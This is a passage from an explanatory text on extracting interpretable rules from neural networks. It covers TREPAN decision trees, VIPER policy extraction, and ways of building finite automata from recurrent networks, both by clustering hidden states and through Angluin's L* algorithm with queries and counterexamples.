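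Each generated input must reach the node in question, so it has to match the answers to all the questions above that node. Within those constraints, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, the spread of that feature's values regardless of the others. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses their frequencies in the training data. For a measured quantity, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves up.

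M-of-N questions make it harder to generate inputs, because an input can satisfy them in several ways. Craven gives an example with a measurement t, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a yes/no feature q that is true half the time. To reach the node, an input must have t above 0.4 and meet at least one of two further conditions, that t is below 0.6 or that q is true. When t is above 0.4, the first condition holds a third of the time and the second holds half the time. TREPAN picks one of the two to impose, with odds in proportion to those chances, so it picks "q is true" three times in five. It then draws the remaining values at random. This slightly distorts the distribution, because q is true in 80 per cent of the generated inputs but in only 75 per cent of all inputs that qualify.

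With enough labelled inputs at the node, TREPAN looks for the question that best separates the network's classes. It measures the mixture of answers by entropy. If a share p of the inputs get the answer "yes" and the rest get "no", the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the answers agree. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes. The gain ratio divides this gain by the entropy of the split itself, that is, of the shares of inputs that go each way.

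TREPAN first finds the single condition with the highest gain ratio, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. Each step adds one condition and either keeps M as it was or raises it by one. The search is greedy: it takes the best step available and stops when no step improves the score. Craven's unit shows how this works at a node where x1 is already known to be true. The irrelevant x4 aside, eight combinations of x2, x3 and x5 remain, and the unit's answer is "yes" for four of them. If all eight are equally common, the search can go as follows:

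| Test | Yes/no answers where it holds | Yes/no answers where it fails | Gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| at least 1 of {x2, x3} | 4 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| at least 2 of {x2, x3, NOT x5} | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two steps are enough to recover the unit's rule. A greedy search can also start from the wrong test. "x1" and "NOT x1" divide the inputs identically, so they score the same, but only the second can be extended to "at least 2 of {NOT x1, NOT x2, NOT x3}". The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis therefore keeps the two best candidates at every step. It also rejects any extension that does not change the split by a statistically significant amount, since a search over so many tests would otherwise add many conditions for tiny gains. Neither version uses a feature in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because generating inputs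 that satisfy several overlapping tests can be computationally very hard.

Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose that 30 per cent of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90 per cent of them. The score is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Another node receives 5 per cent of inputs, and the tree agrees on only half of those, so the score is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. TREPAN expands the first node, although the tree describes the network far worse at the second. A perfect repair would add 3 points to the overall fidelity at the first node and 2.5 at the second.

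In TREPAN, a node stays a leaf if the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same answer. In 1995 the criterion was less than a 5 per cent chance that the most common answer's true share was under 95 per cent. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs that all get the same answer would be enough. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size set by the user. Because TREPAN adds one node at a time, starting with the most useful, a user who wants a smaller tree can stop earlier.

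### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features), recognising promoters in DNA (468 stretches, 57 features), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 features), and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members, 15 features). The promoter set was larger than the one Towell and Shavlik had used. They left out the most predictive vote to make the Congress task harder. The networks had a single hidden layer with at most 40 units, and the tree could have at most 15 questions.

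For comparison, they ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree learner that uses M-of-N questions, directly on the original data. All figures below are percentages on examples held out from both the networks and the trees.

| Measure | Voting | Heart disease | Protein coding | Promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN fidelity | 95.9 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 85.7 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 90.8 | 81.8 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Network accuracy | 92.2 | 84.5 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
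| C4.5 accuracy | 89.2 | 71.0 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 87.8 | 74.6 | 90.9 | 83.5 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other two programs' trees on every task, and the differences were statistically significant on all but promoters. ID2-of-3 also uses M-of-N questions, so the advantage can't come from the form of the questions alone. Trees learned from the network's answers were more accurate than trees learned from the true labels, at least on tasks where the network had learned more than the tree programs could. Craven deliberately chose such tasks for the experiments in his thesis.

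The table also allows a rough estimate of how many of the network's mistakes the trees reproduce, which matters for finding faults. All four tasks have two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of cases that both get wrong is half of what remains after subtracting their disagreement from the sum of their error rates. For promoters, this is (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75 per cent of cases, or about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes. The same calculation shows that the trees reproduce about 90 per cent of the network's mistakes for heart disease, 83 per cent for voting and 58 per cent for protein coding. The MofN rules had reproduced only 10 per cent of the mistakes on their promoter task, though that figure came from training examples. TREPAN does better, as expected of a method that learns from the network's answers, but a reader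 of the promoter tree would still miss more than half of that network's errors.

Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, so we can't tell how much the queries increased fidelity. Based on the error rates for protein coding, the C4.5 trees' fidelity could have been anywhere between 84.4 and 96.2 per cent.

The trees were also small. In the next table, "conditions" counts every condition in every question, so a question of the form "at least 2 of 5" counts as five.

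| Average size | Voting | Heart disease | Protein coding | Promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN questions | 11.2 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| C4.5 questions | 20.1 | 17.5 | 155.0 | 11.2 |
| ID2-of-3 questions | 19.2 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 12.6 |
| TREPAN conditions | 20.8 | 20.8 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| C4.5 conditions | 20.1 | 17.5 | 155.0 | 11.2 |
| ID2-of-3 conditions | 77.3 | 48.8 | 455.3 | 47.5 |

Comparing trees by their number of questions favors TREPAN, which was limited to 15 while the other programs had no limit. The number of conditions is a fairer measure. By that count, TREPAN's trees were far smaller than C4.5's for protein coding, about the same size for voting, slightly larger for heart disease and twice as large for promoters.

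A tree with few questions can still be hard to understand. One tree in Craven's thesis, for recognizing protein-coding DNA, has only two. The first is whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, each about the presence or absence of a particular three-letter word of DNA. Three of those conditions make immediate biological sense, because they require the absence of TAG, TAA and TGA, the words that mark the end of a protein. The second question is whether at least 14 of 28 further conditions hold. A biologist could apply this tree by counting the conditions that hold, but would struggle to say what the second question means.

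### Larger models, and taking TREPAN apart

In his thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 questions and the sample to 10,000 inputs per decision, and added two tasks. The first, NETtalk, involves predicting the stress on each letter of an English word. The second was diagnosing faults on local telephone lines, where the model was an ensemble of twenty voting networks with 10,839 weights and biases on average. TREPAN needed no changes for this, because an ensemble can be queried just as a single network can. Fidelity was 91.0 per cent on NETtalk and 89.3 per cent on the telephone task. On promoters it rose from 85.7 to 89.1 per cent, but the average tree grew from 23.8 conditions to 105.5. Craven attributes this growth to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions, which no small tree can express.

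He also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which mattered. Without M-of-N questions, trees needed more questions to reach the same fidelity on most tasks. On promoters, a tree with a single M-of-N question matched the network better than much larger trees with one feature per question. This comparison favours M-of-N trees, though, because a single question in them may contain a dozen conditions.

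Growing the tree one level at a time, instead of expanding the best node first, made almost no difference to fidelity on any of the six tasks. The expansion score was useful mainly because it lets the user stop at any tree size.

The queries mattered more. When TREPAN had only the training examples, relabelled by the network, fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. For heart disease and promoters, fidelity often fell as the tree grew, which suggests that the questions lower in the tree were fitting chance patterns. Removing the queries made little difference for voting, or for protein coding, where the training data were already plentiful. On the telephone task, removing them raised fidelity from 89.3 per cent to over 95 per cent.

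### Inputs that could never occur

Craven attributes the telephone result to the way TREPAN generates inputs. Drawing each feature separately preserves how common each value is but loses the connections between features, and the telephone data had many known connections. Suppose two yes/no features always agree in real data and each is true half the time. Drawing them independently makes them disagree in half of the generated inputs. With ten such pairs, only one generated input in 1,024, on average, could occur in real data. The network still returns answers for the rest, but nothing in its training made those answers sensible. TREPAN then chooses questions for its tree to fit these answers, leaving fewer questions for the cases people care about.

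In another experiment, Craven had TREPAN ignore the training data when generating inputs and make every possible value equally likely. Fidelity fell considerably for heart disease and NETtalk, and dramatically on the telephone task. So generating inputs from a crude model of the real data worked much better than using no model, and on the telephone task, using only real examples worked better still.

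TREPAN has a partial remedy. Once the tree has split on one of two related features, the training examples that reach the node below reflect the relationship, so the algorithm can estimate the other feature's distribution from those examples alone. Fewer examples give a poorer estimate, so it does this only if a statistical test shows that the distribution at the node differs from the one above. In the experiments, this changed almost nothing, even on the telephone task.

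Better sources of inputs often exist. Biologists have plenty of unclassified DNA, and a robot can save thousands of sensor readings. These records are of little use for ordinary training because they lack labels, but the network can label them for extraction. Where no such records exist, Craven suggests drawing inputs from a Bayesian network that describes the known dependencies between features. Realistic inputs also matter in theory, because the standard guarantees about learning from examples apply only if the examples come from the distribution used to evaluate the learner. TREPAN's examples come from an estimate of that distribution, and general decision trees lack such guarantees in any case.

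Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, took the same approach with ExTree, a program that generates inputs and has the network label them. Across 16 datasets, he found that his methods could extract trees that were more accurate than those learned directly from the data, while keeping high fidelity, but he listed input generation as a topic for future work. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drew new inputs from it. Because values that occur together fall in the same cluster, a mixture can represent relationships between features that are lost when each feature is modelled separately.

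### Trees for networks that act

TREPAN produces trees that predict classes rather than quantities, but Craven applied it to a network that predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark by asking only whether the predicted change was up or down. The tree agreed with the network about 80 per cent of the time after its first question, and further questions barely improved this. Yet the tree, with five questions, would have earned nearly the same profit as the network over the 216 test days. Craven thinks they disagreed mostly on days when the network predicted almost no change. Dancey, who calls rule extraction from networks that predict quantities a neglected field, developed a separate method for them that extracts trees with numerical predictions.

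Craven had better evidence for a similar explanation when he applied TREPAN to a network that controlled lifts. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. In a simulated ten-storey building with four lifts, it learned to decide whether a moving lift should stop at the next floor or continue. The network estimated a Q value for each action, which is the long-run reward expected from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. TREPAN's tree had four questions and chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 per cent of situations, depending on the pattern of traffic. When Craven plotted the Q values, nearly all the disagreements occurred where the two actions had similar values. A plain fidelity score counts these disagreements as heavily as ones where the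 wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

But Craven measured agreement in situations that arose while the network was running the lifts. If the tree ran them instead, one odd decision could lead to a situation that the network would never have reached and for which the tree had no examples. Errors could then compound.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) dealt with both problems in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced an algorithm called VIPER. It repeatedly puts the current tree in control, records the situations that arise, obtains the network's choice for each, and trains a new tree on everything collected so far. This loop comes from DAgger, an earlier imitation learning method. To focus the tree on the decisions that matter, VIPER adds a weighting based on the network's Q values. A situation gets more weight if the worst available action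 would lose a lot of reward, and little weight if all the actions are about equally good.

Bastani and his co-authors wanted trees that a computer could check as well as trees that people could read. A program can work through every branch of a tree and prove a property of it, which is much harder to do for a network. They proved that one extracted tree would never lose a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it came from. The proofs apply only to the trees, so the natural use of such a tree is to replace the network. A tree for the full Atari version of Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of the picture on the screen, because a reader would learn very little from questions about single pixels.

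## How are automata built from a recurrent network's hidden states?

The networks in the previous sections mostly receive a whole case at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that it carries from one symbol to the next. Each hidden state depends only on the one before it and the current symbol:

new hidden state = F(old hidden state, symbol)

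If the task is to accept or reject strings, the network starts from a fixed hidden state, and one of its units gives the answer after the last symbol.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, works in the same way but has only finitely many states. One of them is the start state, some of them are accepting states, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Two states are enough to recognise strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's:

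| State | Next state after a | Next state after b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Odd | Even | yes |
| Odd | Even | Odd | no |

On the string "abba", the automaton moves from Even to Odd, stays there for both b's, and returns to Even, so it accepts. It can read strings of any length because it tracks only whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. Each entry in the table is a rule, such as "IF the state is Even AND the symbol is a THEN move to Odd". Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network means finding a finite set of states that can replace the network's continuous hidden states.

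### The Tomita grammars

Most experiments use seven small languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. Each language has a grammar, a rule for which strings of 0s and 1s belong to it.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 1001 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s is followed by an odd run of 0s | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 1001 | 10001 |
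| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 010 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 000 | 100 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 0101 | 1010 |

The correct automata have three to six states, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Because researchers know these automata, they can check whether an extraction method has found the right one, which is rarely possible with real data.

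The grammars differ in how many strings they accept. Grammar 1 accepts only one of the 32,768 strings of length 15, while grammar 5 accepts half of all strings of any even length. Changing any one symbol of a string that grammar 5 or 6 accepts makes that grammar reject it.

### Dividing the hidden state into cells

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from second-order networks. In such a network, each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit's activation Sⱼ and an input Iₖ:

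new Sᵢ = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ Iₖ), summed over j and k

where g is an S-shaped curve. Each symbol has its own input unit, and only the current symbol's unit is on, so each symbol in effect has its own set of weights for turning the old hidden state into the new one. This suits automata well, because each symbol also has its own column in the transition table.

To extract an automaton, Giles and his co-authors divided each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units, this divides the space of hidden states into q^N cells. The search begins at the network's starting state and tries every symbol. If a symbol leads to an unvisited cell, that cell becomes a new state of the automaton, and the search later continues from the hidden state that first reached it. If the cell has already been visited, the search only records the transition. It ends when every visited cell has a transition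 for every symbol. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges states that give the same result for every further input.

A made-up network with two hidden units, s₁ and s₂, shows the procedure on the language with an even number of a's. With g as the logistic curve, the symbol b changes the hidden state as follows:

new s₁ = g(6(s₁ − s₂))

new s₂ = g(6(s₂ − s₁))

The symbol a gives the same two numbers the other way round. The network starts at (0.60, 0.20) and accepts a string if s₁ ends above 0.5. With q = 3, each activation is low (below 1/3), middle or high (above 2/3). The search goes as follows:

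| Cell | First hidden state | After a | After b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: s₁ middle, s₂ low | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.08, 0.92), in Q | (0.92, 0.08), in R | yes |
| Q: s₁ low, s₂ high | (0.08, 0.92) | (0.99, 0.01), in R | (0.01, 0.99), in Q | no |
| R: s₁ high, s₂ low | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.01, 0.99), in Q | (0.99, 0.01), in R | yes |

The search visits three of the nine cells. P and R are both accepting states, and both lead to Q after a and to R after b, so minimisation merges them into one state. The result is the two-state automaton for this language, where Q is the Odd state.

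The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Even with two intervals per unit, a network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰. The search doesn't have to list them all, because it runs the network only on the cells it reaches, once per symbol. Giles and his co-authors found that it usually reaches far fewer cells than the maximum, but this number isn't guaranteed to be small, and a larger alphabet requires more runs for each cell.

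The method also leaves open which q to use. Giles and his co-authors suggested extracting automata with several values of q from several networks and choosing the small automaton that appears most often. They tested this on a random grammar they had not looked at. They trained networks with 6 and 10 hidden units on 1,000 strings, and three of the four training runs succeeded. A ten-state automaton appeared for q = 2 in one of the larger networks, and for q = 2, 3 and 4 in the smaller one. The other automata were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The ten-state automaton matched the grammar exactly.

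They also followed a network with four hidden units while it learned Tomita's grammar 4. The extracted automaton started small, grew, and then shrank to the correct four states for every q they used. Before that, its size depended on q.

### Clusters instead of a grid

A grid divides the space without regard to where the hidden states lie, so one of its lines may cut through a tight group of them, or a single cell may contain two groups that the network treats differently. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993) that second-order networks tend to form clusters of hidden states that represent the states of an automaton.

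Zeng and his co-authors found the clusters with the k-means algorithm. It places k centres among the recorded hidden states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The user chooses k, so the number of clusters need not grow with the number of hidden units. The search can then try every symbol from each cluster's centre.

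The choice of k matters mainly when k is too small. Suppose that after a 1, hidden states in group A always move to group C, and those in group B always move to group D. If k-means puts A and B in one cluster, a 1 seems to lead from that cluster sometimes to C and sometimes to D, although the network is deterministic. If k is somewhat too large, k-means splits a group into several clusters, which minimisation can merge again.

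Zeng and his co-authors also found that the clusters became unstable on longer strings, so they trained the network with a step function that forces the hidden activations to discrete values. Das and Mozer instead built clustering into training, assuming that each hidden state is one of a few discrete states distorted by errors in the weights. Networks trained in these ways are easy to turn into automata, but Craven's objection to special training applies to them too.

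Other researchers replaced the search with sampling, running strings from the task through the network and recording the transitions that occurred. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, did this with intervals that they could split and merge during extraction. Sampling avoids cells that real strings never reach, much as TREPAN used real records to avoid fitting its tree to impossible inputs. But it can record two different next states for the same state and symbol, or none. In 1998, Schellhammer and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the most frequent transition and sending every missing one to a "rescue state".

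### Jacobsson's review and CrySSMEx

Henrik Jacobsson reviewed these methods in 2005 in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. In his doctoral thesis of the same name, which also begins with a survey of the field, Jacobsson (2006) identifies four common steps: dividing the hidden states into a finite set, running the network to generate states and outputs, building the automaton from the observed transitions, and minimising it. Some methods skip the last step.

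Jacobsson counted eight techniques for the first step alone, but found no study that compared them. No study had measured fidelity separately from accuracy, either. Most of the networks had learned their languages almost perfectly, which makes the two measures nearly the same. The networks were also small, and most only had to accept or reject strings.

Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), needs neither q nor k. It starts with a crude model and produces a series of finer ones, splitting groups of hidden states where it needs more detail and merging groups that behave alike. The models are stochastic, so each transition has a probability. If a group leads to one next group 80 per cent of the time and to another 20 per cent, the model can record both, whereas a deterministic automaton has to leave one out. CrySSMEx stops if it reaches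 a deterministic machine, but one may not exist. Jacobsson tested it on a very large network and a chaotic system, among others. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) applied a variant to a network that predicted language. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) learns the automaton by querying the network as an oracle.

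### Automata that outperform their networks

The networks that learned the unknown ten-state grammar made a few mistakes, usually on less than 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted automaton made none on strings of any length. Giles and his colleagues explain that small errors in a network's hidden state can build up over a long string. This doesn't happen in an automaton, because every transition puts it exactly in one of its states.

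Wang and colleagues examined this advantage in more detail. They trained second-order networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, extracted automata with k-means, and tested both on strings of 200 symbols. On grammar 3, after ten passes through the training data, a network classified 99 per cent of the short strings correctly but only 9 per cent of the long ones. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly. On grammar 5, however, they could not extract the correct automaton until the network stopped making mistakes, after about 800 passes.

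The results for grammar 4 were the most extreme. After 70 passes, the network was right about every short test string but less than 1 per cent of the long ones, while the automaton was right about all of them. (Wang and colleagues label these figures as errors but discuss them as accuracies.) Since there are only two possible answers, the two agreed on less than 1 per cent of the long strings. Like Rule B in the clinic example, the automaton does the task better than the network but describes the network poorly, although it would have seemed an excellent description if tested only on short strings.

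The long test strings were also unusually easy for the automata. Fewer than one in ten million strings of 200 random symbols avoids three 0s in a row, and Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions in their samples, so a machine that rejected everything would have scored almost 100 per cent. This helps explain why even faulty automata outperformed some networks. Two networks with nine hidden units classified every short test string correctly, while the automata extracted from them classified about 93 and 98 per cent correctly. On longer strings, the networks made more mistakes, while the automata made fewer because they were good at rejecting strings and nearly all the long ones should be rejected.

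Wang and colleagues also measured how often extraction succeeds. For each grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each with every k from 3 to 15, for 130 attempts in total. On average, 75 per cent of the attempts gave a perfectly accurate automaton, ranging from 50 per cent for grammar 3 to 100 per cent for grammar 1. Some failures were unavoidable because the networks had never seen a string shorter than three symbols, and the extracted automata had extra states that reflected this limit. For grammar 3, the automata needed six states instead of five, so attempts with k below 6 could not succeed.

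*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) ranked the seven grammars by complexity and extracted automata from several widely used kinds of recurrent network. Extraction worked well for most kinds on the simpler grammars but became less successful as complexity increased. On the most complex grammars, several of the more complicated architectures failed, and only certain kinds of network gave satisfactory results. Successful extraction from one architecture is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even for languages that an automaton with a few states can recognise.

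### Kolen's objection

All these methods assume that a network which behaves like an automaton contains one. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automaton may be a product of how researchers observe the network. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods treat hidden states as the same if they are close together, but states that are close now may not stay close.

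One of Kolen's examples of such behaviour takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step, and drops the whole-number part. The numbers 0.300 and 0.301 become 0.600 and 0.112 after nine steps. Halving the width of the cells delays the problem by only one step. Kolen showed the same effect in a network with three hidden units that outputs A or B at each step. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of a central point. At first they all gave the same output, but by the seventh step they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread throughout the region occupied by the network's hidden states. An automaton with one state for the original group would need several different transitions out of that state, although the network follows a fixed rule.

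Kolen's second argument uses a point moving round a circle at constant speed. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This produces alternating runs of r's and l's, such as rrrlllrrrllll, in which neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. If the observer pools the records of many points with different speeds, the runs can be any length. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to store an unlimited count of r's to check the l's. A context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can describe it, but cannot describe the language produced when the observer divides the circle into three regions. The movement is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

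This second argument applies less directly to extraction than the first, because an extraction method describes one network, while the more complex languages appear only when the observer pools many points. A single point with a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of r-and-l pair. Jacobsson adds that Kolen may be mixing up two effects, since Kolen's observer also divides continuous time into steps. Jacobsson still accepts the basic point that different ways of dividing a continuous space can give different machines. Omlin and Giles (1996) found in practice that their algorithm could extract different automata from the same network.

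Kolen made an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then throw the network away, since the network's real dynamics don't matter to them.

### When a network robustly implements an automaton

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that if a network imitates an automaton robustly, so that small disturbances don't affect its answers, its hidden states must fall into separate closed sets, each with a non-empty interior. The online chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises this result.

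The made-up network for even numbers of a's meets this condition. Its behaviour depends only on the difference d = s₁ − s₂. Let the Even set contain all hidden states with d ≥ 0.5, and the Odd set all those with d ≤ −0.5. From anywhere in the Even set, the symbol a takes d to −0.9 or below, which is inside the Odd set. A disturbance of up to 0.4 in d at every step could not push the network into the wrong set, however long the string.

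For a network like this, a fine enough grid solves Kolen's first problem. A gap separates any two of the sets, so a cell smaller than the gap cannot overlap both. Each cell the search visits then belongs to one state of the automaton, and minimisation merges the cells that belong to the same state. Two researchers could use different grids and still get the same automaton.

Training does not always produce such a network. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the errors of trained networks on long strings to unstable representations of the automaton's states. The made-up network becomes unstable if its weights shrink from 6 to 1.8. Each symbol then reduces the size of d by at least a tenth, and after 50 symbols it is below 0.002, so the answers are only barely correct. If s₁ also has a stray bias of 0.01, the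 network accepts an a followed by thirty b's, although it rejects an a followed by ten. Omlin and Giles proved that a simple algorithm can set the weights of a second-order network so that it represents an automaton stably. Stable networks therefore exist for such languages, though training may not find one.

Wang and colleagues present their success with random initial hidden states as an answer to Kolen. Their results do show that the starting point rarely prevents extraction after enough training and with a large enough k. But they trained a separate network for each starting point, whereas Kolen was concerned with how one trained network separates nearby hidden states. They also used only languages that a finite automaton can recognise, for which training would be expected to produce stable sets.

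The objection still holds for networks that don't implement finite automata. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, show that recurrent networks can learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages, which no finite automaton can recognise. Jacobsson describes a warning sign, proposed in 1997, for cases where nobody knows in advance what a network has learned. If the number of states keeps growing as the grid becomes finer, the network may not be implementing a finite automaton. If the number stops growing, that is some evidence that it is, but tests on a limited set of grids and strings can't rule out that the network and the extracted automaton differ on longer strings.

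Jacobsson replies that real tasks have limited input, and some finite automaton can always reproduce a network's answers on strings up to a fixed length. At worst, the automaton needs one state per string, or 65,535 states for binary strings of up to 15 symbols. He therefore thinks researchers should ask how closely an extracted automaton approximates the network, instead of whether the network is a finite automaton.

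## How is an automaton learned from a recurrent network by queries?

The methods in the previous section start from hidden states and decide which of them count as the same. Another approach starts from strings. Two strings lead to the same state of an automaton if every continuation gets the same answer after both, a definition Kolen took from automata theory. In the language of strings with an even number of a's, "a" and "aaa" lead to the same state, because any continuation that makes the number of a's even after one also makes it even after the other.

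A simple way to learn an automaton from a network is to have the network label every string up to some length, then fit an automaton to the labels. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, credits Vahed and Omlin with an earlier method of this kind. But the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, and finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The L* algorithm, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, avoids both problems by choosing which strings to have labelled.

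### The L* algorithm

L* learns from a teacher that can answer two kinds of query. A membership query, a kind also used in TREPAN, here asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query presents a whole automaton, which the teacher either accepts or answers with a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string and each column for a continuation, and each cell records whether the string followed by the continuation is in the language. The upper part of the table has at least one string for every state found so far. The lower part has every upper string extended by one symbol, which shows where the transitions lead.

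L* can build an automaton only once its table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every row in the lower part matches some row in the upper part. If a row has no match, a transition leads to a state missing from the upper part, so L* moves that row's string there. The table is consistent if any two upper strings with the same row still have matching rows after the same symbol is added to both. If the new rows differ, the two strings belong to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

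For an even number of a's, L* starts with the empty string in the upper part, "a" and "b" in the lower part, and a single column for adding nothing:

| String | First table | After closing the table |
|---|---|---|
| empty | upper: yes | upper: yes |
| a | lower: no | upper: no |
| b | lower: yes | lower: yes |
| aa | | lower: yes |
| ab | | lower: no |

The first table isn't closed, because the row for "a" is "no" and the only upper row is "yes". L* moves "a" up and adds "aa" and "ab" below. Now every lower row matches an upper row, so the table is closed, and no two upper rows are equal, so it is also consistent. The two upper rows become the two states, Even and Odd. The lower rows, together with the row for "a", give the transitions. For instance, "aa" has the same row as the empty string, so an "a" leads from Odd back to Even. The resulting automaton is correct, and learning it took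 five membership queries and one equivalence query.

That run needed no counterexample. Mayr works through a run that does, for the language of repetitions of "ab", including the empty string. L* again closes the table with two states, but this time "a" and "b" have the same row, "no", so they become one state and the automaton wrongly accepts "bb". The teacher returns "bb", and L* adds it and its prefix "b" to the upper part. The table is now inconsistent, because appending "b" to "a" gives a string in the language, but appending it to "b" doesn't. L* adds a column for the continuation "b", which separates the two strings, and the next automaton has the correct three states.

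The number of queries has a firm limit. Suppose the smallest correct automaton has n states, the alphabet has k symbols, and the longest counterexample has m. Strings that lead to the same state always have the same row, so the table can never have more than n different rows. Every counterexample forces at least one new kind of row, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is at most

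(k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n

because there are at most n + m(n − 1) upper strings, k extensions of each, and n columns. For ten states, three symbols and counterexamples of up to 20 symbols, this comes to 7,600.

### Why a network makes a poor teacher

A membership query takes a single run of the network, but an equivalence query is harder to answer. If the network were a finite automaton, a program could run it alongside the proposed automaton and check every pair of states they reach. But a recurrent network may have no finite set of states to check, and it could differ from the proposed automaton on any of infinitely many strings. Testing random strings will find common differences quickly but may take very long to find rare ones.

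Weiss and colleagues instead searched for disagreements between two approximate descriptions of the network, one from L* and one from a coarse partition of the network's hidden states. Their teacher maintains the partition and extracts an automaton from it much as Giles and his co-authors did, with one hidden state representing each cell. If the two automata disagree on a string, at least one is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which.

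The partition starts as a single cell containing every hidden state. The teacher explores it alongside the automaton from L*, feeding the same symbols to both and noting which of the automaton's states goes with each cell. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

- The network and the automaton give different answers on the string read so far. That string is a counterexample, and the teacher returns it to L*.
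- Two strings reach the same cell but different states of the automaton. L* always proposes an automaton with no redundant states, so some continuation must separate the two. The teacher adds this continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network contradicts the automaton on either, L* gets that string as a counterexample. If the network agrees with the automaton on both, its two hidden states behave differently and can't share a cell, so the teacher splits the cell.

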